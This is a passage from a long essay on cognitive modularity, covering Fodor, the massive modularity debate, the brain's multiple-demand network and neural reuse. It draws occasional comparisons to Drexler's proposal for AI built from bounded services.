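Carruthers rejects the remaining premise, premise 5, by using a weaker definition of a module, as a system that lacks access to at least some of the information outside it. Central systems could well be modular in that sense. But Fodor concluded that central systems are not modules in the stricter sense of systems that can use no outside information at all, and redefining "module" does not refute that conclusion.

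### The general system behind the modules

Fodor found his own conclusion depressing. He thought science makes progress when it can find simple subsystems that "behave, in isolation, in something like the way that they behave in situ." Modules meet this condition and central systems do not, so he expected psychologists to learn a lot about perception and very little about thought. He also doubted that central systems would have a distinct place in the brain. Neuroscientists have since proposed a candidate, the multiple-demand network, which becomes more active as many different tasks get harder. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban write in *Modularity in cognition* (2006) that virtually everyone, including Fodor, came to believe that modules of his kind explain little of how the mind works.

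Drexler wanted developers to be able to test each AI service separately, which is close to Fodor's condition for good science. But Fodor's modules supply information to a general system that settles beliefs and makes decisions, and that can draw on almost anything the person believes. People who cite his modules as a precedent for an AI built entirely from bounded services leave out this general system.

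The omitted half resembles the component that worried Ngo, the one that assigns services to new and complex tasks. Withholding information, one of Drexler's safeguards, does little harm to an input system, since vision works well without access to what a person has read about illusions. But each fact withheld from a component that has to settle what is true and what to do next may make its decisions worse, because nobody can list in advance which facts will matter. Drexler could answer that no component needs such a broad job. A system that plans food deliveries has to settle questions about roads, prices and spoilage, and it may do this well enough without access to everything else people know. Fodor's argument does not rule this out, because it concerns a mind that has to form beliefs about any subject.

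## The claim that the whole mind is made of modules

Fodor confined modules to perception and language, and left belief and decision to a general system. Other researchers later argued for *massive modularity*, the thesis that all or nearly all of the mind consists of modules, including the parts that reason, plan and decide. If they are right, a person is a unified agent made entirely or almost entirely of specialized parts, and the mind looks more like Drexler's collection of services than Fodor's account suggests.

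Most supporters of the thesis were evolutionary psychologists, who explain mental abilities by the problems those abilities solved for human ancestors. In 1992 Leda Cosmides and John Tooby listed many modules, including ones for recognizing faces, using tools, perceiving emotions, caring for children and feeling sexual attraction. The anthropologist Dan Sperber went further. As he recalled in *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, he proposed in 1994 that the mind is "modular through and through", with some modules as small as a single concept. Tooby, though he supported the thesis himself, gently warned Sperber against going too far.

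Steven Pinker also saw specialization throughout the mind, but he disliked the word "module". *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020) quotes him calling the word a misleading metaphor. He believed Fodor had coined "massive modularity" as a term of abuse, although Sperber had used the phrase for his own view.

### What was left of Fodor's module

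In *Modularity in cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban define a module as a functionally specialized mechanism. They don't expect all modules to share a fixed list of features, because a mechanism's features depend on its job. Skin, livers and eyes are all specialized, but no single list fits all three. Early vision may work well with little information from the rest of the mind, whereas a system that decides whether to take a risk should take account of how hungry the person is and who else is present. Their definition therefore doesn't require encapsulation, the feature Fodor thought most important.

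Carruthers wrote the fullest defense of the thesis, *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006). He began with a definition of a module that kept five of Fodor's nine marks and ended with one that kept two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Fodor's mark | Carruthers's first definition | His final definition |
|---|---|---|
| Informational encapsulation | Dropped | Dropped |
| Speed | Dropped | Dropped |
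| Shallow outputs | Dropped | Dropped |
| Characteristic pace and sequence | Dropped | Dropped |
| Domain specificity | Kept for all or almost all modules | Dropped |
| Mandatory operation | Kept | Dropped |
| Fixed neural architecture | Kept, though the circuitry may be scattered | Dropped |
| Characteristic breakdowns | Kept | Kept |
| Limited central access | Kept | Kept |

Carruthers could not require each module to have its own circuitry, because he allowed modules to share parts. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, compare this to carpentry, where making a chair and making a canoe are different processes but may use the same saw. Sharing makes modules much harder to separate, since taking away the saw to stop the canoes would stop the chairs too. A dissociation might not reveal this sharing, because damage to a part that only one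 module uses would impair that module alone, even if the two had everything else in common.

### Narrow and wide encapsulation

Carruthers did keep a weaker form of encapsulation. A system has *narrow-scope encapsulation*, which is Fodor's kind, if it can use none of the information stored outside it while it works. It has *wide-scope encapsulation* if at least some of that information is unavailable to it. For example, a clerk locked in a room with one manual is encapsulated in the narrow sense, while a clerk who may open every file in the building except one is encapsulated only in the wide sense.

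The wide sense of "module" excludes very little. Sperber finds it hard to think of any mental device that could consult everything the mind stores. Barrett and Kurzban allow a module to search widely as long as it processes what it finds in a specialized way. They borrow Pinker's example of an internet search engine, which does one particular job but has access to the entire internet.

A module can also receive information as an input, without consulting anything. The philosophers Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny argued in 1999 that people can't be using an encapsulated module to understand other minds, because almost any fact may bear on whether someone is lying. In their example, Max's confederate says he drew money from their London bank today, and Max might doubt him because it was a public holiday, there was a blackout, or someone saw the confederate in New York.

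Carruthers, in *Moderately Massive Modularity*, answered that a module could handle this case with a very small store containing the rule that people who have not recently done some notable thing believe that they have not done it. From this rule, the module infers that the confederate is lying if he did not withdraw the money. It then queries other systems about whether he did. One returns the answer that he did not, because the banks were closed, and the module infers that he is lying.

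The module uses only the information in its own store, yet a fact about opening hours changes its conclusion because the module can receive any fact that another system sends it. This kind of encapsulation would not give Drexler the protection he wanted from boundaries, since he relied on components never receiving certain information.

Wilson (2008), in *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*, complained that a module with so few requirements is hardly more than a component. He also objected to how Carruthers had chosen which marks to drop. Carruthers dropped some merely because reasoning or memory might lack them, and Wilson thought the same method would eliminate every mark on the list. In *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, Carruthers describes a more principled method, which is to examine the main arguments for massive modularity and adopt whatever notion of a module they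 support, though this works only if the arguments are good.

### Three arguments for the thesis

The *argument from design* concerns how evolution builds complex things. In Wilson's summary, it has three premises.

1. Biological systems are designed systems, which natural selection constructs in small steps.
2. Complex systems of this kind need a massively modular organization.
3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
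4. So the human mind has a massively modular organization.

Premise 2 assumes that selection can improve one part of a complex animal only if that part can change without disturbing the rest. But many traits cannot change independently. Having two lungs, for example, depends on the same developmental processes that make the left and right sides of the body match (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Brain areas also seem to grow in step, so selection may be unable to enlarge one by itself. *Structural flaws* (2008) adds that a modular mind is not necessarily the best kind, and that even if it were, this would not show that it evolved.

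Cosmides and Tooby made a related argument that selection would have favored specialized systems because they solve problems such as finding food and mates faster and more reliably than general ones. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, replied that this gives no reason to prefer modules to what he called the Library Model, in which general-purpose processors draw on specialized bodies of information. A general-purpose processor with the right information may solve these problems as well as a set of specialized systems.

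Carruthers never set out his *argument from animals* in steps, but Wilson reconstructed it.

1. Animal minds are massively modular.
2. Human minds are extensions of animal minds, made in small steps.
3. So human minds are massively modular.

Wilson accepted that a massively modular mind would still be massively modular after one small change. But many small changes could add up to a mind that is not, just as losing one hair never makes a man bald but losing enough hairs does. Human minds have had at least five million years to diverge from those of other living animals. Wilson also doubted premise 1, that animal minds are massively modular. Carruthers supported it with findings such as separate visual systems for identifying objects and locating them, but most of this research shows only that animal minds have some organization, not that their parts are encapsulated or that each deals with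 only one subject.

The third argument is the *argument from computational tractability*. A computation is tractable if a brain can finish it with the time and energy available.

1. The mind works by computation.
2. All mental computations must be tractable.
3. Only systems with wide-scope encapsulation can compute tractably.
4. So the mind consists entirely of systems with wide-scope encapsulation.
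5. So the mind is probably massively modular.

Samuels objected to premise 3 in 2005 on the grounds that a tractable system must avoid using all the information it has, but can still have access to all of it. For example, a system with access to a million beliefs can look at the five most promising and then stop. Premise 3 is tempting because a brain could never check every combination of even 100 beliefs for contradictions, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. But a sealed module with 100 beliefs in its own store would also never finish if it tried every combination, so encapsulation isn't enough for tractability either.

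The step from 4 to 5 also fails. Even if all modules have wide-scope encapsulation, it does not follow that everything with wide-scope encapsulation is a module. In *Simple heuristics meet massive modularity* (2008), Carruthers conceded that research on simple mental shortcuts undermines one of the main arguments for massive modularity as philosophers usually understand it. He still thought that a revised notion of a module could save the thesis.

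Because the general arguments are this weak, the thesis needs evidence of particular modules outside perception and language. The best-known candidate is Cosmides's module for detecting cheaters, meaning people who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. The evidence comes from a task in which people see cards and a rule of the form "if p then q", and choose which cards to turn over to check whether the rule has been broken. In a 1992 version by Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug, the rule was that anyone who has worked for 15 years receives a pension. People told to think like workers tended to look for employers who withheld an earned pension, while people told to think like employers looked for workers who drew a pension they hadn't earned.

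The rule was worded the same way for both groups, so something besides its logical form guided their choices. That could be a cheater-detection module, or it could be general reasoning by people looking for whatever would hurt their side. Evidence from brain damage and developmental disorders could help decide between these explanations, but so far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who reason badly about social exchange have had other social impairments too. In *Massive Modularity*, Villena (2023) asks whether the thesis is better treated as a method for discovering evolved traits than as a claim about what the mind is made of, though the cheater research would be worth doing either way.

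### Getting information to the right module

In 2000 Fodor asked how information would reach the right part of the mind if every part dealt with only one subject. This is the *input problem*. If one module handles triangles and another handles squares, something has to tell the two shapes apart first, and it must accept both, which makes it more general than either module. Adding more specialized sorters does not help, because something would have to choose among them.

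Barrett's reply, in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* (2005), compares modules to enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Many kinds of molecule mix together in a cell without anything sorting them. Each enzyme has a site that fits only certain molecules, and it acts on those and releases products that other enzymes may then use. Modules could share a common pool of information in the same way, each taking what matches its template and returning the result. They could also attach tags that change how other modules treat a piece of information. Barrett and Kurzban give the simpler example of eyes and ears. Light and sound reach both, but eyes process only light and ears only sound, so neither needs a router.

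This reply shows that Fodor's regress is avoidable in principle. It is most convincing when the right inputs share a simple form, as with light, which is physically different from sound. Cheating has no particular look, so a template for it would have to pick out promises, burdens and benefits in situations that have almost nothing else in common. The template would then contain much of the general understanding that Fodor thought necessary.

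Another difficulty is that the same information may match more modules than the brain can run. Sperber suggested that resources could go to whichever process has the most prominent inputs, without a central system to allocate them. He imagined waking up and seeing a wet street, from which he would infer that it had rained. But the city washes the street on the first of every month, and today is the first. The wet street and the date together remind him of the washing, so he does not infer rain. Sperber admitted that this line of investigation was vague, and the example does not explain why the memory that comes to mind would usually be the relevant one.

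Like Fodor's sorting device, the learned router in a mixture-of-experts model accepts every kind of input. However, it needs no prior information about the experts' subjects, because training shapes the router's choices and the experts' specialties together.

### Combining information from different modules

People can think about horses and university courses in a single thought. The *integration problem* is that if each module deals with one subject, something that isn't limited to one subject has to combine their results.

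Carruthers proposed that the language system combines the modules' results. Even Fodor counted language as a module, and it has to receive results from all the other modules if people are to talk about those results. Suppose someone is trying to remember which corner of a room an object is in. A module for geometry supplies "The object is in the corner with the long wall to the left", and a module for the properties of objects supplies "The object is in the corner near the red wall". Grammar allows one phrase inside another, so the language system can merge the two sentences into one that mentions both the long wall and the red wall.

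The person can then say this sentence silently. The language system understands speech as well as producing it, so the silent sentence comes back as an input, and the other modules can work on its meaning. Carruthers thought that repeated cycles could produce conscious thinking about any subject. He called his view only "moderately" massive because he accepted that such general thinking exists, although he explained it in terms of modules. He also granted that people can entertain new suppositions that no module or set of modules supplies, such as that someone has moved the object.

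The evidence from people with severe aphasia is a problem for this proposal. Some of them had almost normal nonverbal intelligence, and S.A. and P.R. could make sense of pictured events, which usually requires relating people, objects and actions. Carruthers could reply that these tasks do not combine subjects in the way he had in mind, or that enough of the language system survived to combine them. With either reply, he would still have to explain how the combining works without the ability to form sentences, which was central to his account.

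### Whether modules and a single agent are rivals

Pietraszewski and Wertz think most of this debate rests on a misunderstanding. They distinguish three levels for describing a mind. At the *intentional level*, a person sees, wants and decides. At the *functional level*, there are only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. The *implementational level* covers the physical workings of the brain. They compare these to the taste of vanilla ice cream, the structure of the vanillin molecule and the physics of its particles. All three descriptions can be true, but looking for the taste in a drawing of the molecule would be a mistake.

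On their reading, Fodor worked at the intentional level. His modules are the parts of the mind that a central agent cannot control, as when a person who knows that two lines are equal cannot make them look equal. A mind made only of such parts would have many parts acting on their own, with no agent in control of them. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where there is no central agent. The "I" that consults memories and makes decisions is itself the product of many mechanisms, none of which has access to everything. At this level, they argue, defining a mechanism by whether it has access to everything else in the mind makes no more sense than defining breathing by its access to every other process in the body.

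If this is right, modules are compatible with a unified agent. "She decided to leave" and "many specialized mechanisms together produced her departure" can describe the same event. Specialization at the functional level gives no reason to expect disunity at the intentional level, which supports the cautious argument about neural networks. However, the distinction does not explain how the mechanisms come to act together, and it would hold whether or not anyone could remove one of them.

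Pietraszewski and Wertz go too far in treating all mechanisms as equally encapsulated. A researcher can compare two mechanisms without assuming a central agent, by changing what a person believes and seeing which mechanisms respond. If planning responds to many more such changes than vision does, vision is more encapsulated in a purely functional sense.

Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, agrees that researchers should say which level they mean, but denies that the two sides were simply misunderstanding each other's terms. That would be true only if critics of massive modularity meant encapsulation by "module" and supporters meant only specialization. Egeland shows that many on both sides mean domain specificity, which makes sense without any central agent. Barrett and Kurzban, for instance, call domain specificity a necessary consequence of specialization.

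Pietraszewski and Wertz chose Dan Chiappe and Russell Gardner as typical critics because Chiappe and Gardner wrote that "we" sometimes have to think about a new problem and cannot rely on a response that evolution prepared. Egeland points out that Chiappe and Gardner defined modules as specialized mechanisms, and that their use of "we" proves little. Biologists often write about genes as if they had strategies, without believing that genes make plans.

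Egeland's most important objection concerns the claim by Pietraszewski and Wertz that massive modularity is "boringly axiomatic" because it follows from natural selection. Selection does imply that an evolved mind consists of evolved mechanisms, their by-products and random effects. But Pietraszewski and Wertz also reject general-purpose mechanisms as inadequate, and that does not follow. Egeland uses a simplified form of the Price equation to make the point:

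Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the value of some trait in each organism, w is the organism's fitness, roughly its number of surviving offspring, and a bar marks an average. The equation gives how much selection changes the trait's average value. The change is positive whenever organisms with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and no term in the equation depends on whether the trait is a narrow mechanism or a general one.

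Therefore, only experiments can show whether people have domain-general mechanisms, and whether each mechanism has its own brain circuitry. Egeland asks researchers to specify which marks they mean and derive predictions from them, such as whether people who do well on one kind of mental task also tend to do well on others.

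## The brain network that takes part in many kinds of task

If people have a domain-general mechanism with its own circuitry, some part of the brain should become more active whenever a task gets harder, whatever the task is about. In 2000 the neuroscientists John Duncan and Adrian Owen noticed that imaging studies of very different tasks showed activity in much the same parts of the frontal lobes. Similar activity appeared in the parietal lobes, toward the top and back of the head. Duncan named these regions the *multiple-demand network*.

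Researchers usually find the network by scanning volunteers during an easy and a hard version of one task and subtracting the easy scan from the hard one. For example, a volunteer might remember four locations on a grid in the easy version and eight in the hard one. Both versions involve looking at a grid and pressing buttons, so the difference between the scans mostly reflects the extra demand on memory. A region belongs to the network if it is more active during the hard version of many dissimilar tasks.

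Averaging across brains could have created the apparent overlap between tasks. *Structure, function and connectivity fingerprints of the frontal eye field* describes how Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested this. They gave volunteers easy and hard versions of several tasks, including arithmetic and memory for words and locations, and still found the overlap when they compared activity within each person's brain.

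### The core and its surroundings

*A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (Assem, Glasser and colleagues, 2020) maps this network in detail. The study used scans of 449 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large effort to map the brain's connections, and looked for areas that responded to three different kinds of demand. In the memory task, people spotted pictures that matched the one two places back, which is harder than watching for a single fixed target. In the reasoning task, they judged whether two patterned objects differed in shape or texture, and then whether a second pair differed in the same way. In the easier version, a word on the screen told them which feature to compare.

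The last comparison was between spoken arithmetic problems and spoken stories. Earlier work had found that arithmetic activates the network strongly, although solving arithmetic problems and listening to stories are not a hard and an easy version of one task. Because people heard the problems, any activity shared with the other two tasks was unlikely to come from looking at pictures.

A program divided each half of every person's cortex into 180 areas, and 27 of these were more active under all three demands. The researchers call ten of them the core because they responded more strongly than the average of the 27 in at least two of the three comparisons. The other 17 form a weaker surrounding set, the penumbra. Together, the 27 areas make up nine patches in each half of the brain: six in the frontal lobe and the neighboring insula, two in the parietal lobe and one in the temporal lobe. While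 people rested, activity in the core areas rose and fell together, even when the areas were far apart.

The researchers repeated the analysis on two separate groups of 210 people and found 24 of the 27 areas in one group and 25 in the other. The network's outline is therefore fairly stable, although the number ten depends partly on the cutoff they chose.

### Duncan's account

Duncan and his colleagues explain the network's wide involvement by a job that nearly all demanding tasks have in common.

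1. A complex task has parts, and a person can work on only a few at a time. The network helps to split the task and select the part to do now.
2. For that part, the network assembles a *task model*. This represents the current goal, the rules that apply, the relevant things in view and the possible actions, each in its proper role.
3. The contents of the model come from specialized regions. Each area of the network has its own connections to those regions, and strong connections within the network bring the contents together.
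4. The model influences the specialized regions in turn, favoring information and actions that serve the goal.
5. When the person finishes that part, a new model replaces the old one.

Suppose someone is making pasta for a guest who is allergic to nuts. She has to choose a sauce, boil the pasta and set the table. While she chooses the sauce, the model contains the goal of finding one without nuts, the rule that she must read the label first, the jars on the shelf and the act of reaching for one. Visual regions recognize the letters on a label, the language network processes their meaning, and memory supplies the fact that cashews are nuts. The network that takes part in many kinds of task has to connect the cashews with one particular jar, so that she puts back that jar and not the one beside it. Once she has a safe sauce, she no longer needs to think about labels and can turn to the boiling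 time.

People with major frontal damage sometimes break a rule even though they understand it. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* calls this *goal neglect*. For example, a cook with this problem might repeat that her guest can't eat nuts and still add nuts to the meal.

Healthy people also have trouble organizing complicated tasks, and some have more trouble than others. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to solve new problems for which prior knowledge is not enough. According to *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, the errors linked to low fluid intelligence increase with the number of rules in a new task. Rules can cause mistakes even when people know they do not currently apply. Adults reasoned better about visual puzzles when they worked on them in smaller parts, according to research cited in *Cognitive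 segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* (O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022).

Brain activity fits Duncan's account less neatly. In *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network*, Shashidhara, Assem and colleagues (2024) scanned 37 people who performed three tasks on pictures of faces and buildings: remembering earlier pictures, switching between rules and holding back a response. Patterns of activity in the network differed strongly between tasks. The difference between faces and buildings was clearest in visual cortex and in frontal and parietal regions next to the network's core. This is roughly what the account predicts if the network organizes what to do while other regions supply the details.

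However, a model that ties each thing to its role should also produce patterns specific to combinations, such as remembering a face. Single neurons in monkeys often respond to such combinations. In the human scans, the effects of task and picture mostly added together. A scan pools the activity of many neurons, so it could have missed these patterns, but this part of the account still lacks good evidence in humans.

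### Damage to the network

To find out whether people need the network, Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 patients with damage to limited parts of the cortex. In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010), they reported that damage to each of three parts of the network, two frontal and one parietal, predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage outside these regions did not.

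The frontal and parietal lobes also contain parts of the language network, some right beside multiple-demand regions. If people reason in words, damage to language regions might have caused part of the loss. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied the same 80 patients again to separate the two networks in their 2018 paper, *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*. They first mapped the multiple-demand network in 63 healthy volunteers and the language network in 220. They then gave each destroyed voxel a weight equal to the share of volunteers in whom it had been active, and added up the weights for each patient.

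Because the researchers could not test the patients before their injuries, they estimated each patient's earlier fluid intelligence from age and knowledge of word pronunciation, which brain damage affects less. They then compared the estimate with the patient's current scores on puzzles.

| Damage to | Correlation with change in fluid intelligence | Correlation with verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|
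| Multiple-demand network | −0.304 | 0.171 (not significant) |
| Language network | 0.043 (not significant) | −0.275 |

Verbal fluency here means the number of words beginning with a given letter that a patient could produce in a minute, minus the part of that score that fluid intelligence predicts. A negative correlation means patients with more damage did worse. The table shows a double dissociation, so the total amount of damage cannot explain the results.

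The effects are modest. The correlation of −0.304 means that damage to the multiple-demand network accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in the loss of fluid intelligence. The study also excluded people with obvious aphasia, who would have provided the hardest test of whether reasoning survives without language. Still, damage to the language network affected the patients' verbal fluency but had no detectable effect on their reasoning.

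*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, found, however, that the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network did not predict puzzle scores among the 176 patients with usable scans. In all, 227 patients and 165 healthy people tried 12 puzzles in which they had to choose the missing piece of a pattern. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average, patients with right frontal damage 6.5, and patients with left frontal damage 7.7. Patients with damage elsewhere solved about 8.1, which was not significantly below the healthy group after adjusting for age and earlier ability.

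Part of the conflict may come from how the two teams measured damage. Woolgar and colleagues used the volume of the network that a patient had lost, whereas Cipolotti and colleagues used the share of the patient's lesion that fell inside the network. For example, one patient might have a lesion of 2 cubic centimeters entirely inside the network, and another a lesion of 60 cubic centimeters with 20 inside. The second lesion destroys ten times as much of the network, but on Cipolotti and colleagues' measure it scores 33 percent and the first scores 100 percent.

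The 2010 study found a strong correlation of −0.65 in patients with parietal damage, but it included only nine such patients. Cipolotti and colleagues looked for the same effect in a larger parietal group and found a correlation of −0.06. They accept that their results do not rule out a role for the whole network, and one part of it, in the right frontal lobe, did predict scores in their analysis. The lesion evidence is therefore much stronger for the network's frontal regions than for its parietal ones.

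### A maze for humans and macaques

Carruthers's argument from animals assumed that animal minds are massively modular. A general-purpose network in monkeys would count against that assumption. Mione, Prins and colleagues (November 2026) compared humans and monkeys directly in *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*. They scanned 34 people and two macaques during a maze task. A goal appeared briefly on a grid and vanished. At each step, the human or monkey had to look toward whichever of two open locations led to the goal. The control task had no goal and only one open location at each step, so it involved similar eye movements but no decision about the route.

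In humans, the maze activated all the core areas of the multiple-demand network and neighboring regions that help direct attention in space. The combined results from the monkeys matched the human results in several places, including the middle surface of the frontal lobe and the region around the insula. On the outer side of the frontal lobe, the monkeys had one large active patch where humans had several distinct ones.

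The two animals also differed from each other. Only one showed activity in the parietal lobe, a major part of the human network, and only the other showed activity spreading to the lower part of the outer frontal lobe. Even with a lower threshold, the researchers found no parietal activity common to both. Each of these human features appeared in one monkey, so the results don't show that macaques lack them, but two animals are too few to show what is typical.

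The monkeys also did only one kind of task, and a network counts as "multiple-demand" only if it responds to many. But Mione and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some of the same regions responded when macaques switched tasks or looked away from a target. Together, these results make it likely that macaques have a general network, so Carruthers's assumption is doubtful.

### How general the network is

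*Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* (Jackson, Rich and colleagues, 2025) points out that "domain-general" can mean several things. A network might merely become active in many tasks, which could happen if it only registered effort. It might also carry information about the details of each task, and it might use the same cells to do so. It might even represent the same rule in the same way wherever the information came from.

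To test these possibilities, 32 people did one task with either sounds or pictures. They heard four tones and picked out the highest, or saw four lines and picked out the shortest. One of two rules then determined which button to press for each position in the series, and both rules applied equally to tones and lines.

A program could identify which rule a person was applying to tones or to lines from activity in the network. Many of the same voxels carried the information in both cases, but the patterns that distinguished the rules for tones did not distinguish them for lines. The network seems to reuse its resources for both senses but encode the rules differently for each. However, each voxel contains tens of thousands of neurons, so separate groups of neurons within a voxel might still handle the two senses.

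The areas of the network also differ in how strongly they respond to each kind of task. In the data from Assem and colleagues, all 27 areas responded to memory, reasoning and arithmetic demands, but some frontal areas responded more strongly to memory, others to reasoning, and several parietal areas to arithmetic. These differences were very stable between two groups of people. The pattern of responses across the areas correlated at more than 0.98 between the groups for the same task, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 between different tasks.

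The preferences may matter most when a task is fairly easy. *Not All Stroop-Type Tasks Are Alike* (Müller, Cieslik and colleagues, 2024) describes evidence that an undemanding verbal task mainly activates the left side of the network, and that the right side also becomes active as the task gets harder. Even difficult tasks may not always engage the network. Some studies find little activity in it when people struggle to make out a faint or blurry image, perhaps because extra organizing would not help them see it.

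A more surprising exception is that the network can be less active at the start of a hard task than at the start of an easy one. *Domain-general demands that deactivate multiple-demand regions* (Gezici, Oymagil and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in four imaging experiments that used extended tasks of differing difficulty. In one, 24 people listened to letters and compared each with the letter either one or three places back. In another, 30 people judged by touch which of two raised shapes was larger. Once a block of trials was under way, the network was more active if the task was hard, as usual. In a fifth experiment, people's pupils shrank as they prepared for more demanding tasks, although pupils normally widen with mental effort.

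Gezici and colleagues think that people begin a long task by setting up a program for the whole task, and that this differs from controlling each step. The result from the letter task may have a simpler explanation, because people had nothing to compare during the first three trials of a hard block. But the touch task had no such gap, so this cannot explain the effect in general. The finding fits poorly with Duncan's account, in which the network assembles a program for behavior. Either other regions set up the overall plan, or more activity in the network does not always mean that it is doing more.

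### Why mental abilities go together

Egeland suggested testing whether people who do well on one kind of mental task also do well on others. Scores on a wide variety of mental tests do correlate positively, so someone who is good at number puzzles will probably also do better than average at tests of memory or vocabulary. *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* describes this correlation as the finding behind the concept of fluid ability.

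One explanation is a general ability that contributes to every test. Another is that each test uses many parts of the mind, and any two tests share some of them. A small example shows that both explanations can predict exactly the same scores. Let A, B and C be scores on three tests, and let each lowercase letter be an ability that varies between people independently of the others, with a variance of 1.

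General ability: A = g + a, B = g + b, C = g + c

Shared parts: A = p + q, B = q + r, C = r + p

Each score is the sum of two abilities, so its variance is 2. Any two scores have one ability in common, so their covariance is 1. The correlation between any two tests is therefore

1 / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

under both explanations. In the first case, g contributes to everything. In the second, no ability contributes to all three tests, although anyone looking only at the scores might infer that one does.

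Positive correlations do not refute massive modularity, because Carruthers allowed modules to share parts. If a shared part works well in someone, that person would tend to do better at every task that uses it.

*Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* reports brain scans of 60 people who did 12 tasks from an intelligence test. The researchers compared the active regions for every pair of tasks, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. The average was 0.8 and the lowest was 0.7. This shows that the tasks share a lot of circuitry, although some of the overlap probably comes from looking at a screen and pressing buttons.

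The multiple-demand network might provide something like g, or it might be a collection of parts that different tests use in different proportions. The stable preferences of its areas favor the second possibility. Patients with frontal damage also show that fluid intelligence does not cover every general ability. According to *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, their loss of fluid intelligence fully accounts for their poor performance at sorting cards by rules that change, but not for their trouble handling several tasks at once.

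### A central executive or another specialized part

Psychologists have often explained mental control by a *central executive*, a component that directs the others. The multiple-demand network resembles one because it takes part in tasks on almost any subject and appears to coordinate specialized regions. But these experiments do not show that it decides what a person wants, because the experimenters set the goals, paid the volunteers and rewarded the monkeys with fruit smoothie. How a person chooses between goals is a separate problem of action selection.

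The network is better understood as another specialized part, one that organizes demanding tasks whatever their subject matter. Fodor doubted that central systems, which settle what to believe about everything, would have a distinct place in the brain. This network has one, but its job of keeping track of the current task is much smaller.

In Duncan's account, the brain's organizer needs to hold less knowledge than Ngo expected of a component that assigns services, because it can draw on knowledge in other regions as each step requires. It would still be hard to remove cleanly. The hopeful argument from the brain relies on patients who lose one function and keep most others, but damage to this network, at least in its frontal regions, can weaken a person's ability to solve many kinds of new problems.

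## One brain region, several uses: neural reuse and neuronal recycling

The multiple-demand network takes part in many tasks because most demanding tasks need organizing. Regions known for much narrower functions are also active during other tasks. Broca's area, part of the left frontal lobe best known for its role in producing speech, becomes active when people prepare a movement, put actions in order, or recognize and imitate what someone else is doing. The fusiform face area responds to cars and birds as well as to faces.

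Anderson (2010) argued that neural reuse, the use of the same brain circuitry for several functions, is the rule. Reuse differs from the changes that follow an injury because a circuit can gain a new function while keeping the old one. The circuit's internal wiring may hardly change, since new connections to other circuits can be enough.

Anderson argued that, in evolution, reusing an existing circuit is often easier than building a new one, so a typical region should contribute to many kinds of task. Newer abilities should also draw on more widely scattered regions. By the time language evolved, for example, useful circuits already existed all over the brain, and there was no reason for them to be next to one another.

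### Counting the uses of a region

To test this, Anderson collected 1,469 imaging experiments from eleven domains: performing actions, inhibiting actions, observing actions, vision, hearing, attention, emotion, language, mathematics, memory and reasoning. Each experiment compared a task with a control task. He divided the cortex into 998 small regions, assigned each reported activation to the region with the nearest center, and counted the domains in which each region was active.

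Of these regions, 968 were active in at least one experiment, and 92 percent of those were active in two or more domains. On average, a region was active in 4.3 of the eleven domains. When Anderson used 66 large regions instead, the average rose to 9.1.

Language activated the most widely scattered regions, followed by reasoning and memory, while attention activated the least scattered. This only loosely fits the prediction about newer abilities. Language was significantly more scattered than vision, action and attention, but not significantly more than reasoning or memory. The language category also covers listening, reading and speaking, and this variety alone could scatter the activity.

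To explain the scatter, Anderson suggested that each circuit performs a fairly fixed low-level operation that serves different purposes in different abilities. If any small circuit could do any job, the brain would do better to build each new ability in one place, because long connections use energy. On Anderson's view, language and reasoning differ less in which regions they use than in which regions work together. An earlier analysis of his supports this, because the domains shared many regions but each had its own pattern of regions that were active together.

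Evidence for a few cases of reuse comes from brain stimulation as well as from brain activity. When doctors stimulated a site in the left parietal lobe, patients had trouble both with arithmetic and with telling their fingers apart. In another experiment, magnetic pulses over the same part of the brain disrupted people's awareness of their fingers and their ability to compare numbers. One circuit may serve both abilities, but a current or pulse that reached two neighboring circuits would have the same effect.

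### How much of the overlap comes from averaging

Some of this overlap may come from averaging across people whose brains differ. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, warn that blurring the scans before averaging, as researchers often do, can also create false overlap. Anderson's count is vulnerable to both problems. He accepted activations up to 13 millimeters from a region's center, and the average region had only about eleven activations, so a few misplaced ones could easily add a domain or two to its count.

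Broca's area is a likely victim, because frontal language regions lie right beside multiple-demand regions. Mapping each person separately can tell the two apart.

The objection does not account for all the overlap, because the multiple-demand regions respond to many tasks even within one person's brain. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues mapped each child's brain separately, without blurring the scans, and found that voxels that responded most to written words also responded to pictures of tools in a stable pattern. Each voxel was three millimeters wide, so the scans could not show whether the same neurons responded to both or whether the voxel contained separate clusters of neurons for words and tools.

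The stimulation study by Schalk and colleagues suggested that the face area may also respond to cars without helping people see them. Anderson's average of 4.3 therefore probably overstates how many kinds of task depend on a typical small region, though some regions clearly serve several.

### Reading and the visual word form area

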